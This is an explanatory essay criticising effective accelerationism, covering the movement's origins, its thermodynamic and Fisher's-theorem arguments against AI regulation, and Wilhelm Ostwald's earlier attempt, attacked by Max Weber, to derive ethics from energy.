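# Criticisms of effective accelerationism: energy use, human values and the social media precedent

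## What effective accelerationism claims and what its critics answer

Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc) want technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), to develop as fast as possible with little or no regulation. The movement began on Twitter (now X) in 2022. Its founders measure a civilisation's progress by the energy it uses and regard economic growth as the continuation of a process that physics already describes. Critics reply that using more energy is not the same as living better, that the movement's supporters ignore harm AI is doing now, and that releasing AI without rules would repeat the mistakes of social media.

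### Origins

In May 2022 a Twitter account named Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, announced "effective accelerationism". According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, several users asked what the term meant, and the political scientist Samo Burja complained that "accelerationism" had become a buzzword. A newsletter that month appeared under four pseudonyms: Beff Jezos, bayeslord, zestular and creatine_cycle. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, which designs computer hardware for AI.

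Verdon explained his motives later that month in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). Around the end of 2021, he saw pessimism about technology spreading online. He thought this was dangerous because believing in a bad future makes it more likely. He and bayeslord wrote a manifesto, and he set out to "engineer a movement of viral optimism about the future".

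Some of these ideas came from the British philosopher Nick Land, who had written that capitalism and AI, both accelerating, would end in a "techno-capital singularity", a point at which technology outstrips people's ability to contain it. The journalist Kevin Roose described Land's influence in a New York Times article that Low (2023) reposted. The founders adopted the singularity as a destination, along with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, which they credit to Land in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, their 2022 statement of the philosophy. Land describes capitalism as an autonomous force that reshapes society. The founders add that this process is good and that people should help it along.

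The word "effective" plays on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many effective altruists fear that a sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity and want AI companies to be cautious. The e/acc founders reject that caution. They single out the "anti-AGI factions" of effective altruism (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people at most intellectual work). Followers call such opponents "doomers" or "decels" (short for deceleration).

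Outsiders could not always tell whether e/acc was a joke. In *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant had taken it for irony. Another answered that its followers seemed earnest and had some influence on Twitter, but had achieved little that was concrete. Even so, in 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their social media profiles. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) reports that Andreessen also called Beff Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism". Andreessen published his own manifesto in October 2023, which, according to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, formalized a position that had already caught on among technology executives.

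### The argument

The founders' reasoning depends on two concepts from physics, free energy and dissipation. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work, such as the energy in a charged phone battery. As the phone runs, that energy turns into heat, which warms the room slightly but can no longer power the phone. Physicists call this change dissipation.

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system fit what an observer can see of it. When someone pours milk into coffee, the milk is at first in one place, which relatively few arrangements of its molecules allow. Vastly more arrangements have the milk spread through the whole cup. Mixed coffee therefore has higher entropy, and the milk does not separate out again. Entropy rises as a system uses up free energy.

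With those terms in hand, the argument of the *Notes* and of Verdon's interview runs in four steps.

1. Nature favours systems that capture more energy. The founders take this from the physicist Jeremy England and his hypothesis of dissipative adaptation, about how matter with an outside source of energy tends to arrange itself. "Favours" here means "makes more probable". Verdon's illustration is that a human body produces far more heat than a rock of similar mass.
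2. Life, intelligence and markets are systems of this kind. Organisms copy themselves, and more copies consume more free energy. Intelligence helps them spot patterns that lead to resources. Companies and states are "meta-organisms", wholes made up of many agents, and capitalism moves resources towards the ones that are useful to civilisation.
3. Speeding these systems up is good. The founders want to follow the "will of the universe" towards civilisations that find and use free energy on ever larger scales. This is why they like the Kardashev scale, a ranking of civilisations by the power they command.
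4. Regulation slows them down, so governments should mostly leave technology to the market.

Much of the *Notes* argues against regulation, and this argument barely depends on thermodynamics. It starts from Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, a result in population genetics. As the founders state it, a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members, or dw̄/dt ∝ Var(w), where w is fitness and w̄ its average. Suppose ten firms sell the same product at the same price. Customers have no reason to switch, and the average firm gets no better. If two of the firms find a cheaper method, customers move to them and the average improves, and the more the firms differ, the faster this happens. Rules that make every firm behave alike remove the differences that competition depends on. The founders add that regulators see only part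 of an economy and work from crude models of it, and that a corrupt or mistaken authority at the top of a hierarchy damages everything below it.

Many people who have never heard of e/acc would accept much of this, but the theorem gives no reason to call the winners good. In biology, fitness means leaving more descendants. The nearest equivalent for a company is growing faster than its rivals, and a product that people cannot stop using may be very fit in that sense.

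The step from what nature favours to what people should do is also odd. If physics already pushes civilisation towards growth, it is not obvious why growth needs a movement. Verdon answers that optimism makes a better future more likely and pessimism makes it less likely. He may be right, but then people have a choice, and a tendency in nature does not settle what they should choose.

### The cosmic version and the ordinary one

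Not everyone who uses the label accepts all of this, and the differences affect which criticisms apply.

The founders' version goes far beyond economic growth. The *Notes* express "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", meaning that minds may as well run on machines as on brains. Verdon counts himself among the "post-humanists", who believe intelligence must move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars. The *Notes* compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. In a post that Reason quotes, Verdon wrote that his side was building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

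Critics and defenders disagree about whether this amounts to a willingness to see humans replaced. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded in December 2023 that it does, and that Verdon would accept a future in which AI had killed everyone. Defenders answer that Verdon values consciousness and would count its loss as a disaster. The *Notes* do assert, without evidence, that unconscious AIs would lose out to conscious ones. But this defence would still allow a universe full of conscious machines and no humans.

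Mowshowitz also estimated that perhaps 15% of people who put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles share the founder's position. He attributes the figure to "surveys" but does not say who ran them, how many people answered or what the question was. The figure is therefore a poor measurement, and is better read as a hostile but attentive observer's impression that most followers did not agree with the founder on this point.

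The ordinary version of e/acc is much simpler, and holds that technology has mostly made life better, that AI will probably do the same, and that the risk of catastrophe is small enough to accept. In the comments under *What is up with e/acc*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, one reader wrote that to most e/acc supporters, slowing AI looks like stalling penicillin. Another divided the movement into camps and guessed that the smallest is the people who think humans deserve to be replaced. This reader guessed that the largest camp thinks current AI is not very dangerous and that proposals to regulate it look like attempts to centralise power. A third objected that plain optimism about AI should not count as e/acc, because the manifesto's goal is the singularity itself.

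These are guesses by forum users, and nobody in the thread had counted, but the distinction is real. Someone who holds the ordinary version relies on the record of past technologies and a low estimate of the risk, and makes no claim about what the universe favours. A critic therefore has to answer with evidence about harms and about how regulation works.

### Three objections

The most prominent dispute about e/acc is over whether advanced AI could cause human extinction. The three objections that follow do not depend on the answer.

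**Energy use is not human flourishing.** A reader of the *Notes* illustrated this with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should return its nutrients to the soil. The doctor spends the appointment explaining the nitrogen cycle to her. The explanation may be true, but it is no reason to let her die. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap, meaning that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be done. Mowshowitz and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction from AI, see their dispute with Verdon similarly. They think they largely agree with him about where his programme leads, but disagree about whether anyone should want that outcome.

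An accelerationist can make the more modest claim that energy use is only a proxy for what matters. A proxy is something people measure in place of what they value because it is easier to measure. Exam marks, for example, are a fairly good proxy for learning until pupils study only how to pass the exam. Whether people's lives get better as their societies use more energy is then a factual question, and the *Notes* contain no data on it. Verdon comes closest to answering it in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, where he says that people cooperate more when an economy is growing than when they have to divide a shrinking one. This is at least a claim about human beings that evidence could support or weaken.

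**The movement overlooks harm that AI is already doing.** Émile Torres, a philosopher who criticises both e/acc and effective altruism, raises this objection in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Torres imagines a map of ideologies five feet across, on which the two movements are about an inch apart because both look to much the same distant future. AI ethics, which deals with the exploitation of workers, biased algorithms, disinformation and environmental damage, is about three feet away. If the critics are right, a philosophy that weighs benefits on the scale of galaxies will tend to treat any present harm as negligible.

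Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, found something similar when they compared one text from each of three camps in the debate over AI risk. They found that Andreessen's manifesto, their accelerationist text, recasts worries about inequality and ethics as ideological or irrational. Because they read no other accelerationist text, the finding is stronger evidence about Andreessen than about e/acc supporters in general. They also criticize some scholars who stress present harms for writing as if reform were futile.

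Accelerationists reply that delay harms people too, and the comparison with penicillin illustrates this well. If a cure arrives a year late, people die whom it would have saved, even if nobody can name them. The comparison is a good argument against a ban on AI but a weaker one against rules on how companies build and release AI products, since medicines are subject to similar rules and patients still get them.

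**Unregulated AI would repeat what went wrong with social media.** David Swan of the Sydney Morning Herald has argued that AI needs guardrails so that Silicon Valley does not repeat its "myriad mistakes". Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, warned in December 2023 against bringing the old start-up motto "move fast and break things" to AI. The strongest form of the objection is that social media companies released their products to enormous numbers of people before anyone knew the effects, and earned money by holding attention. By the time researchers and parents raised the alarm, the products were part of daily life and hard to change. AI companies with the same incentives and no more oversight may well repeat this pattern.

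Verdon distrusts the proposed remedy. He told Fridman that some AI regulation would serve regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors, and that talk of doom helps them do it. This is a serious worry, but it is not evidence that social media did well without regulation. Verdon's account of how e/acc began also gives the critics some support, because he said that the pessimism he wanted to fight had spread through algorithmic amplification.

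### The movement in 2026

Verdon appeared in *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. Silverstein (2026), in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, dated its Sundance Film Festival premiere to 27 January 2026, and Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, gave 27 March for its general opening. Screen Daily's reviewer thought that Verdon and the other optimists largely offered "a facile sales pitch".

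In March Verdon debated Vitalik Buterin, founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. Buterin argued for defensive acceleration (d/acc), his proposal to speed up protective technologies first. Andreessen's firm ran the episode again on its main show on 9 April as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). A long interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, followed in July. It was recorded for a second documentary, which Hsu and his co-producers discuss in Manifold's *Machine God*. Physics is still part of Verdon's case, and the interview's chapter on the e/acc "physics framework" lasts nearly 23 minutes.

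It is less clear who else belongs to the movement. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, watched *The AI Doc* and noted that Verdon had perhaps the most screen time of the optimists. In her blog post *What is up with e/acc*, she suspected that e/acc barely exists, and that journalists who need an opponent for AI safety choose it because it is more colourful than the real opposition. She pictured that opposition as an AI company employee who has never thought hard about the risk. On LessWrong, where the post also appeared, one commenter called e/acc "a brief meme, which died" and recalled large meetups in London that no longer take place. Another thought Grace had undercounted, because many people in the technology industry hold the ordinary version of the view without using the name.

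## The founding argument from thermodynamics

The e/acc founders present their programme as a consequence of physics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* they write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy. They attribute this to Jeremy England's hypothesis of dissipative adaptation, which they trace to a theorem they name after Chris Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. Verdon repeated the claim on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he said that configurations of matter better at acquiring free energy and dissipating heat are "exponentially more likely".

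The theorem is sound and does contain an exponential, but it does not compare one future with another. England and two colleagues extended it to make that comparison. Their result has four terms, and the founders use one of them.

### The Crooks relation

Newton's laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time. If someone films billiard balls colliding on a table without friction and plays the film in reverse, viewers cannot tell that it is reversed. On an ordinary table they can, because friction slows the balls to a stop. In the reversed film, balls at rest start to roll by themselves while the cloth grows slightly colder.

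In 1999 Crooks showed how improbable the reversed film is. His relation takes the probability that a system follows a particular path and divides it by the probability that it follows the same path backwards:

P(path) / P(reversed path) = exp(ΔQ / kT)

Here ΔQ is the heat the system releases into its surroundings along the path, T is the temperature of the surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts a temperature into an energy. The fraction ΔQ/kT is the entropy the surroundings gain, in units of k. The ratio therefore grows exponentially with this entropy.

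A process that releases 3kT of heat is about 20 times more likely than its reverse. One that releases 30kT is about ten trillion times more likely, and at room temperature 30kT is less energy than a single particle of visible light carries. Everyday events release far more. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critical LessWrong post that checks the e/acc physics, uses the example of a billiard ball. A 170-gram ball rolling at two metres a second leaves about 0.34 joules of heat in the cloth, or roughly 8 × 10¹⁹ kT. The odds against the ball rolling back are a number with more than 30 billion billion digits.

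The relation, however, only compares a path with its own reverse. It explains why smoke and ash do not turn back into coal, but it gives no reason to expect coal to burn in the first place. Coal has lain in the ground for some 300 million years, although burning it would release a great deal of heat. The founders need to compare a future with a large civilisation that uses a lot of energy to a future without one.

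### Comparing two futures

Perunov, Marsland and England (2016), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, used the Crooks relation to make a comparison of this kind. They consider a large collection of particles that starts in condition I and, after a fixed time, may have reached condition II or condition III. A condition is something an observer can recognise, such as "seed" or "plant", and it covers an enormous number of microscopic arrangements. Their result is:

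ln [π(I→II) / π(I→III)] = −Δ ln⟨p_f / p_bz⟩ + ln [π_rev(II→I) / π_rev(III→I)] + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the ratio of II's probability to III's. If the right-hand side is zero, the two are equally likely, and if it is positive, II is more likely. Δ means the value for II minus the value for III.

The expression with p_f and p_bz measures how far each outcome is from thermal equilibrium. The Boltzmann distribution, p_bz, describes how matter is distributed over its possible arrangements when left undisturbed for a long time, and p_f is its actual distribution at the end. The minus sign makes outcomes closer to equilibrium more likely.

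The expression with π_rev is the chance that a system returns to its starting point by retracing its usual route, as a plant would if it shrank into a seed by growing in reverse. Surprisingly, an outcome is more likely when the way back is easier. Perunov and colleagues explain this with a chemical reaction that has to get over an energy barrier. A lower barrier speeds up the reaction in both directions, much as a lower mountain pass makes it easier to travel either way between two valleys. The expression therefore favours outcomes close to the starting point with few obstacles in between, and counts against a complicated outcome that needs many unlikely steps.

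Ψ is the average dissipated work, divided by kT. Dissipated work is the work an outside force does on the system, minus any part the system keeps as free energy. More dissipated work makes an outcome more likely, and the founders rely on this part of the result.

Φ is a correction for unreliability. The more widely the dissipated work varies across the routes to an outcome, the less likely the outcome. To a first approximation, Φ is half the variance of the dissipated work (measured in units of kT), so doubling the spread quadruples Φ.

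The paper includes an example in which only Ψ matters. A particle sits in the middle one of three hollows, with a barrier of height ΔE on each side. An oscillating force repeatedly lowers the left hollow and the left barrier together. When the left barrier is at its lowest, a hop to the left is exp(ΔE/2kT) times more likely than a hop to the right. The hop to the left releases exactly ΔE/2 of heat, while the hop to the right releases none. With a barrier of 10kT, the more dissipative hop is about 148 times more likely.

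This is exactly what the founders describe, but the physicists had to design the force carefully to get it. They kept the way back equally difficult on both sides and removed the spread in dissipation. They write that the idea that probability flows towards greater dissipation is "too simple to be true in general".

The other terms can change the answer. Suppose that II again beats III by 5 on average dissipation, but loses 2 because its dissipation is less reliable and 6 because it is harder to reach. The total is −3, which makes II about 20 times less likely than III even though it dissipates more. Nobody can simply look up these numbers for a forest or an economy. The LessWrong critic accepts the derivation but considers the quantities "pretty much impossible to compute" for a whole planet, and concludes that predicting whether life will arise somewhere still requires studying the chemistry.

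### Heat that does not count

Two features of the result cause particular difficulty for e/acc.

In a steady state, Ψ and Φ are equal and cancel out. The heat a system gives off while staying in the same condition does not make that condition any more probable. This weakens Verdon's comparison of a human body with a rock. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts and is in much the same condition an hour later, so nearly all of that heat cancels out in this way. Growth and reproduction are different because they change the system in ways that are very hard to undo.

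The result also concerns how much energy a system dissipated on its way to an outcome, not how much it will dissipate afterwards. Perunov and colleagues give the example of a wine glass that resonates with a song. The glass absorbs energy from the sound until it shatters. Its history was exceptionally dissipative, but the shards no longer resonate well, so they absorb less energy than the intact glass did. A civilisation that burned through its resources and collapsed would also have a dissipative history.

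England is cautious about how far the idea extends. Dissipation can determine which outcome occurs only if a great many outcomes are about equally easy to reach, and in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (2015) England calls this assumption "a speculative hypothesis that must be tested empirically". Neither that article nor the 2016 paper applies the theory to markets or states. The 2016 paper's examples include sand dunes, snowflakes, hurricanes and bundles of protein filaments.

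The founders' ambitious reading has a precedent, though, in an earlier draft of the 2016 paper. There, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) argued that matter driven by an outside force has "a general tendency" to organise itself by reliably absorbing and dissipating energy. An example in the published version also supports one claim in the *Notes*, that nature favours things that copy themselves. Two types of self-copying particle, A and B, start with one individual each, and B divides faster. Among outcomes with the same chance of reversal, the most likely are those in which almost all the particles are B, and these outcomes also produced the most entropy.

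In the paper's illustration, B divides twice as fast as A, and after ten units of time the expected number of Bs is about 22,000 times the expected number of As. But the physicists acknowledge that anyone would predict this from the growth rates alone. The model also leaves out hunger, and its individuals almost never die. It shows that a thermodynamic description of competition can be consistent with a Darwinian one, under conditions that no real population experiences for long.

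### Why the universe does not qualify

The formula applies to a system that exchanges heat with large surroundings at a constant temperature (a heat bath) while an outside force does work on it. Perunov and colleagues also assume that the force acts long enough for the details of the system's starting state to stop affecting its behavior. A laboratory dish of bacteria meets the first two conditions if it stands in warm water and someone shakes it regularly. So does a puddle of chemicals on the early Earth that lightning occasionally strikes.

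As far as anyone knows, there is nothing outside the universe as a whole to do work on it. The LessWrong critic allows that the edge of the observable universe might act as an extremely cold heat bath, but no known force supplies the universe with fresh free energy. Ordinary thermodynamics therefore predicts that the universe will use up its free energy and slowly approach equilibrium.

If the universe did aim for entropy, life would be a poor way to produce it. The critic cites a 2010 inventory by Lineweaver and Egan in which the boundary of the observable universe has by far the most entropy. Supermassive black holes come next, nineteen orders of magnitude below the boundary, and stars are forty-four orders of magnitude below it. The critic estimates that throwing bacterial food into any realistic black hole produces more entropy than letting bacteria eat it, however long they keep dividing.

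An accelerationist may object, correctly, that nobody in the movement wants to feed black holes. The *Notes* say that matter converts free energy "to more entropy" when they describe the physics, but the aim they give the movement is for civilisations to convert free energy "to utility". Utility is a much better aim, but it does not appear in the Crooks relation or in England's result. The founders added it themselves, as the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald added a moral command to the physics of energy a century earlier.

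### The Earth, a tree and Mercury

Verdon can answer part of this by giving up the claim about the universe. He told Fridman that thermodynamics "rules the meso scales", the middle range between the quantum world and the cosmos, where life exists. The Earth is a natural test at that scale, since it receives energy from the Sun and radiates heat into cold space.

Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 1,361 watts per square metre. The Earth intercepts this light over the area of a disc, but its spherical surface is four times larger, so the average over the surface is about 340 watts per square metre. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect roughly 30% of it. The planet absorbs the remaining 240 watts or so, and over the long run it radiates the same amount back into space as heat.

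A lifeless Earth that reflected as much sunlight as the real one would radiate just as much heat. Bare rock turns the sunlight it absorbs into heat at once. A leaf stores some of the energy in sugar, which may feed a caterpillar and then a bird, but this energy eventually turns into heat too. Life also doesn't produce extra entropy by lowering the temperature at which the heat is given off, because a planet that radiates 240 watts per square metre has an effective temperature of about −18°C as seen from space, whether or not anything lives there.

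Plants slightly increase the amount of sunlight the Earth absorbs, because forests are darker than sand or snow. If removing all vegetation raised the share of sunlight the Earth reflects from 30% to 31%, the planet would absorb about 3.4 watts per square metre less, a fall of 1.4%. This is only an illustration, and changes in cloud and ice on a lifeless planet could push the total either way. All of humanity's power use comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre. Painting the whole planet black would increase absorption by over 40%.

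The LessWrong critic makes the same point on a smaller scale, with a single tree and its soil enclosed by an invisible wall that lets light and heat through but no matter. If the tree dies and rots, the sunlight that used to fall on its leaves warms the soil instead, so the dissipation hardly changes. The dead state is closer to equilibrium, and the critic judges it easier to reach from a seed, since a seed can rot in far fewer steps than it takes to grow into a tree. Both considerations favour bare soil, so the wall will contain only that in the long run.

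The critic bases this ranking on intuition and doesn't calculate the terms. The example also puts life at one unfair disadvantage, because a tree behind a wall has nowhere to spread its seeds. But it shows that a living thing can closely match England's description of a system and still gain nothing from its ability to capture energy.

Mercury receives between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight as the Earth per unit of surface area, depending on where it is in its orbit. Its radius is 0.38 times the Earth's, so its total is between about two-thirds and one and a half times the Earth's. Mercury therefore dissipates about as much solar energy as the Earth does, yet it has no life. The amount of energy a planet dissipates thus doesn't indicate whether anything is alive on it. This does not refute England's result, which compares different outcomes for the same matter, not two different planets.

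### What remains of the argument

Verdon's case would be stronger if it started from stored energy instead of sunlight. Sunlight turns into heat whatever happens, but uranium in the ground undergoes little fission unless someone builds a reactor or a bomb. The LessWrong critic mentions nuclear fission as perhaps the most thermally disruptive thing humans have done. An industrial civilisation dissipates energy in ways that would not otherwise occur, and a growing one is not in a steady state, so Ψ and Φ need not cancel.

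This reasonably describes what industrial societies do, but it does not show that such societies are probable. Under the same formula, outcomes that are harder to reach are less likely, and a nuclear power station is about as hard to reach from a lump of ore as anything on Earth. The critic also notes that humans only began building nuclear reactors and weapons in the 1940s, so this kind of dissipation cannot explain how complex life arose.

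Verdon also told Fridman that, according to the laws of physics, "the future is going to be better and grander statistically". The stored-energy version might give some support to "grander", but none of the four terms measures whether anything is better.

Thermodynamics also took up much of his 2026 debate with Buterin on the a16z crypto show. The chapters on first principles and on entropy and civilisation ran for more than 21 minutes before the two men reached their core disagreement.

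### Direction and speed

The *Notes* ask people to accelerate a process, but thermodynamics does not determine how fast a process should run, and often it cannot even be used to predict how fast it will run. At room temperature and ordinary pressure, graphite is more stable than diamond, yet diamonds in jewellery do not visibly change because the energy barrier between the two forms is so high. Chemists study such barriers in a separate field called kinetics.

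England's result gives the odds of an outcome after a fixed period, but it does not rank a fast route above a slow one. A tank of petrol gives off about the same heat whether a driver burns it over a week or a fire burns it in a few minutes, but the difference matters a great deal to the driver.

Time also matters because some mistakes are permanent. The critic uses England's estimate of the entropy that one bacterium produces when it divides to calculate how long two bacteria would take to merge back into one by chance. It would take so long that nobody would see it happen even if bacteria had covered every planet in the Milky Way since the universe began. In the same way, a system may fall into a dead state and have no realistic way back, even if a living world would have dissipated more energy over the following billion years. Someone who worries about an irreversible disaster can therefore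 accept everything in England's paper and still want to go slowly.

### Fisher's theorem and regulation

The second scientific claim in the *Notes* is that Fisher's theorem, which relates the growth of average fitness to the variance in fitness, is a reason to oppose regulation.

The arithmetic works for companies as well as animals, at least in a simple case. Suppose half of an industry's output comes from firms growing by 10% a year and half from firms that are not growing, so average growth is 5%. A year later the growing firms have a slightly larger share of the industry, and average growth has risen by about 0.24 percentage points. Now suppose one half grows by 20% and the other shrinks by 10%. The average is again 5%, but the variance is nine times as large, and after a year average growth has risen by about 2.1 points, also nine times as much.

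Reducing variance is not necessarily harmful. If a regulator bans the shrinking firms' product because it is dangerous, and the growing firms carry on as before, the variance falls to zero and average growth jumps to 20% immediately. Selection would have produced the same result more slowly, while customers kept buying the dangerous product. Selection also reduces variance as it removes what does badly. Whether a rule helps or hurts depends on what it removes, which Fisher's theorem does not cover.

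The founders would answer that regulators cannot tell in advance which products will turn out well. This is a good argument for letting people try new things, and against a rule that required every AI company to build the same system. It is a weaker argument against rules aimed at a harm people already understand, such as bans on lead paint, because regulators can write those rules without predicting how the industry will develop.

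The theorem also counts only variation that offspring inherit, and it isolates the effect of selection from other influences. Mutation, chance and a changing environment can reduce average fitness even while selection raises it. Companies inherit traits much less reliably than animals do, because they copy rivals, replace managers and change direction. A company can also grow quickly by leaving others to bear the damage it causes.

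Selection also works only if failures stay contained. When one start-up collapses, its competitors survive and can learn from its mistakes. If a single mistake affects everyone at once, no unaffected group is left to do better, and variety among companies gives much less protection.

Verdon applies the principle to governments as well as companies. He told Fridman that he wants healthy competition among governments, and the *Notes* look forward to an "archipelago of network states" with different systems of government. That reasoning gives some support to letting different places try different rules for AI and comparing the results.

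## Wilhelm Ostwald's energetic imperative and the attempt to derive values from energy

Even if the founders were right that matter tends to form civilisations that use more and more energy, people would still have to decide whether that was good. More than a century ago, the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald thought he could answer such questions with the laws of energy, and the sociologist Max Weber explained at length why he could not. Ostwald is a good test case because the law he relied on most, the second law of thermodynamics, is true.

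### Ostwald's imperative

Ostwald, born in Riga in 1853, helped found physical chemistry and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1909. He also championed energeticism, a theory in which energy, not matter, is the basic ingredient of the world. For years he denied that atoms existed, and the experiments that confirmed them discredited the theory. His ethics required only the fact that free energy cannot be recovered once it has dissipated, so they did not depend on energeticism.

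Ostwald compared wasting energy to the sin against the Holy Ghost, the only unforgivable sin in Christian teaching. According to the encyclopedia entry *Ostwald, Wilhelm (1853–1932)*, he believed that value would mean nothing in a world where time could run backwards. In such a world, a farmer could reverse a barn fire and would have little reason to prevent one.

In 1908 Ostwald ended a popular book about energy with a chapter on "sociological energetics". *Energetic Foundations of a Science of Culture* followed in 1909, and in 1912 he collected about 50 essays as *The Energetic Imperative*. The imperative was to waste no energy and to put it to use.

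Ostwald measured waste with a fraction he called the *Güteverhältnis*, which an engineer would call efficiency. If someone puts in a quantity A of raw energy and gets a quantity B in the form they want, the fraction is B/A, which is always less than one. A petroleum lamp of his day turned about 2% of its fuel's energy into light, and a gas lamp with an incandescent mantle about 10%, so the gas lamp gave the same light using a fifth of the energy.

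Ostwald applied this idea to almost everything. He preferred peace to war because fighting wastes energy, and he thought that law and order improve a society much as the mantle improves the lamp. Injustice also wastes energy by provoking resistance, so he regarded Kant's categorical imperative (act only on rules you could want everyone to follow) as a special case of his own. He wanted linguists to construct an artificial language because natural ones cause wasteful misunderstandings. He ranked science as the highest form of culture because, as *Ostwald, Weber und die 'energetischen Grundlagen' der Kulturwissenschaft* explains, he thought it achieved the most for the least energy.

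### Weber's objection

Weber reviewed Ostwald's 1909 book the year it came out. He admired Ostwald as a thinker but described the book as "pitifully bad" in the review, which was translated into English in 1984 as *"Energetic" Theories of Culture*. He objected most to what he called naturalism, the attempt to derive value judgments from scientific facts.

Much of the review works out the consequences of Ostwald's fraction. A cabinet-maker may use a great deal of energy to produce a perfect table, but the table contains no more usable energy than a lump of wood of the same size, so by Ostwald's standard the work is a waste. Similarly, if the purpose of punishment is to remove offenders using as little energy as possible, hanging is better than prison, which needs walls and guards. Weber argued that if Ostwald rejected this conclusion, he must have been relying on some other standard without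 saying so.

Ostwald had also written that the general problem for living things is to secure the longest possible life, counting the species as one collective being. Weber asked why he should care about "the species", and how a duty to do so could follow from an efficiency ratio. The founders of e/acc face the same question when they ask people to serve the "meta-meta-organism that is our civilization".

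Part of Ostwald's value judgment came from the name of the fraction. Jon Mark Mikkelsen, who translated the review with Charles Schwartz, points out in the *Translator's Note to "Energetic" Theories of Culture* (1984) that *Güte* can mean goodness or kindness. German had neutral technical words for efficiency, so the translators chose "goodness proportion" to show how Ostwald turned a description into praise. The *Notes* similarly describe having more entities consume free energy faster as "more optimal", thermodynamically speaking. Something can only be optimal for a purpose, and the *Notes* have not yet given one.

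Weber was even harsher about Ernest Solvay, the Belgian industrialist to whom Ostwald dedicated the book. Solvay wanted to calculate how much energy each person contributes to society by multiplying the energy they could put to use by a coefficient for its social usefulness. If a composer and a miner each have 100 units of energy, and their coefficients are 0.2 and 0.8, the miner contributes four times as much. Leaving aside the practical difficulties of measurement, Weber objected that nobody could measure these coefficients even in principle, because they express an opinion about composers and miners, and he and Solvay would choose different numbers.

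Ostwald has defenders. Stewart, in *Sociology, Culture and Energy*, blames Weber's review for sociologists' long neglect of him and argues that he still has something to offer the study of energy and society. Weber himself thought it entirely proper to draw up energy accounts for industries and economies. The imperative is also good practical advice, because people need energy for whatever they want to do and should usually avoid wasting it. But like advice to be careful with money, it leaves open what they should use the energy for.

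### Different rules from similar physics

Ostwald and the e/acc founders both argue from a law about energy to an instruction for civilisation. This similarity is not evidence of influence, since the founders credit Jeremy England and Nick Land in the *Notes* and do not mention Ostwald.

Their instructions differ, though. If one society uses 100 units of energy at 10% efficiency and another uses 40 units at 50%, the first gets 10 useful units and the second gets 20. Ostwald would call the second more advanced, while someone who ranks civilisations by total energy use would choose the first. The two positions partly overlap, because Ostwald also wanted people to find new sources of raw energy, and the founders want civilisation to convert energy into "utility", which a wasteful society does badly. But Ostwald worried about waste in a way the founders do not. He thought a lasting economy had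 to live on the sunlight that arrives each year, and he regarded using up the coal reserves as squandering an inheritance.

Ostwald also concluded that a process has a best speed, and that going faster than this is uneconomical. In principle, a process wastes the least free energy when it runs infinitely slowly, but an infinitely slow train would be useless. Running the train faster makes it useful but also destroys more free energy. The best speed lies between the two extremes, so his version of thermodynamics does not support accelerating without limit.

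Other writers have drawn further rules from the same physics. Clément Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2013) traces "thermoethics" back to Ostwald and discusses Robert Freitas's rule that people should minimise entropy. The founders of effective accelerationism say the universe favours the opposite.

More recently, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, agreed with e/acc about the physics and disagreed about what to do. They call growth in complexity a physical imperative of the universe, and write that halting it would contradict the nature of life. They also worry that waste heat from computing could overwhelm the Earth. Their basic equation is:

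total dissipation = present dissipation − waste that AI removes + energy that AI uses

If present dissipation is 100 units, and AI removes 30 units of waste while using 10, the total falls to 80 and society has 20 units to spare. On the path Zhu and Zhu call accelerationist, society puts all 20 into more AI and keeps growing until its dissipation is just below the most heat the planet can get rid of. On the environmentalist path, it leaves much of the saving unused. They prefer a centrist path, on which society uses the savings but never goes back above 100.

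They reject the accelerationist path because a civilisation running at its limit could not absorb a surprise, such as an enormous solar flare. They give no figure for the limit, so it is hard to judge how close the danger is. Their stated reason for the cap is that they want humanity to survive, a goal they did not derive from thermodynamics.

### From "is" to "ought"

The is-ought gap comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he noticed that writers on morals slipped from "is" to "ought" without comment, and he asked them to explain the step.

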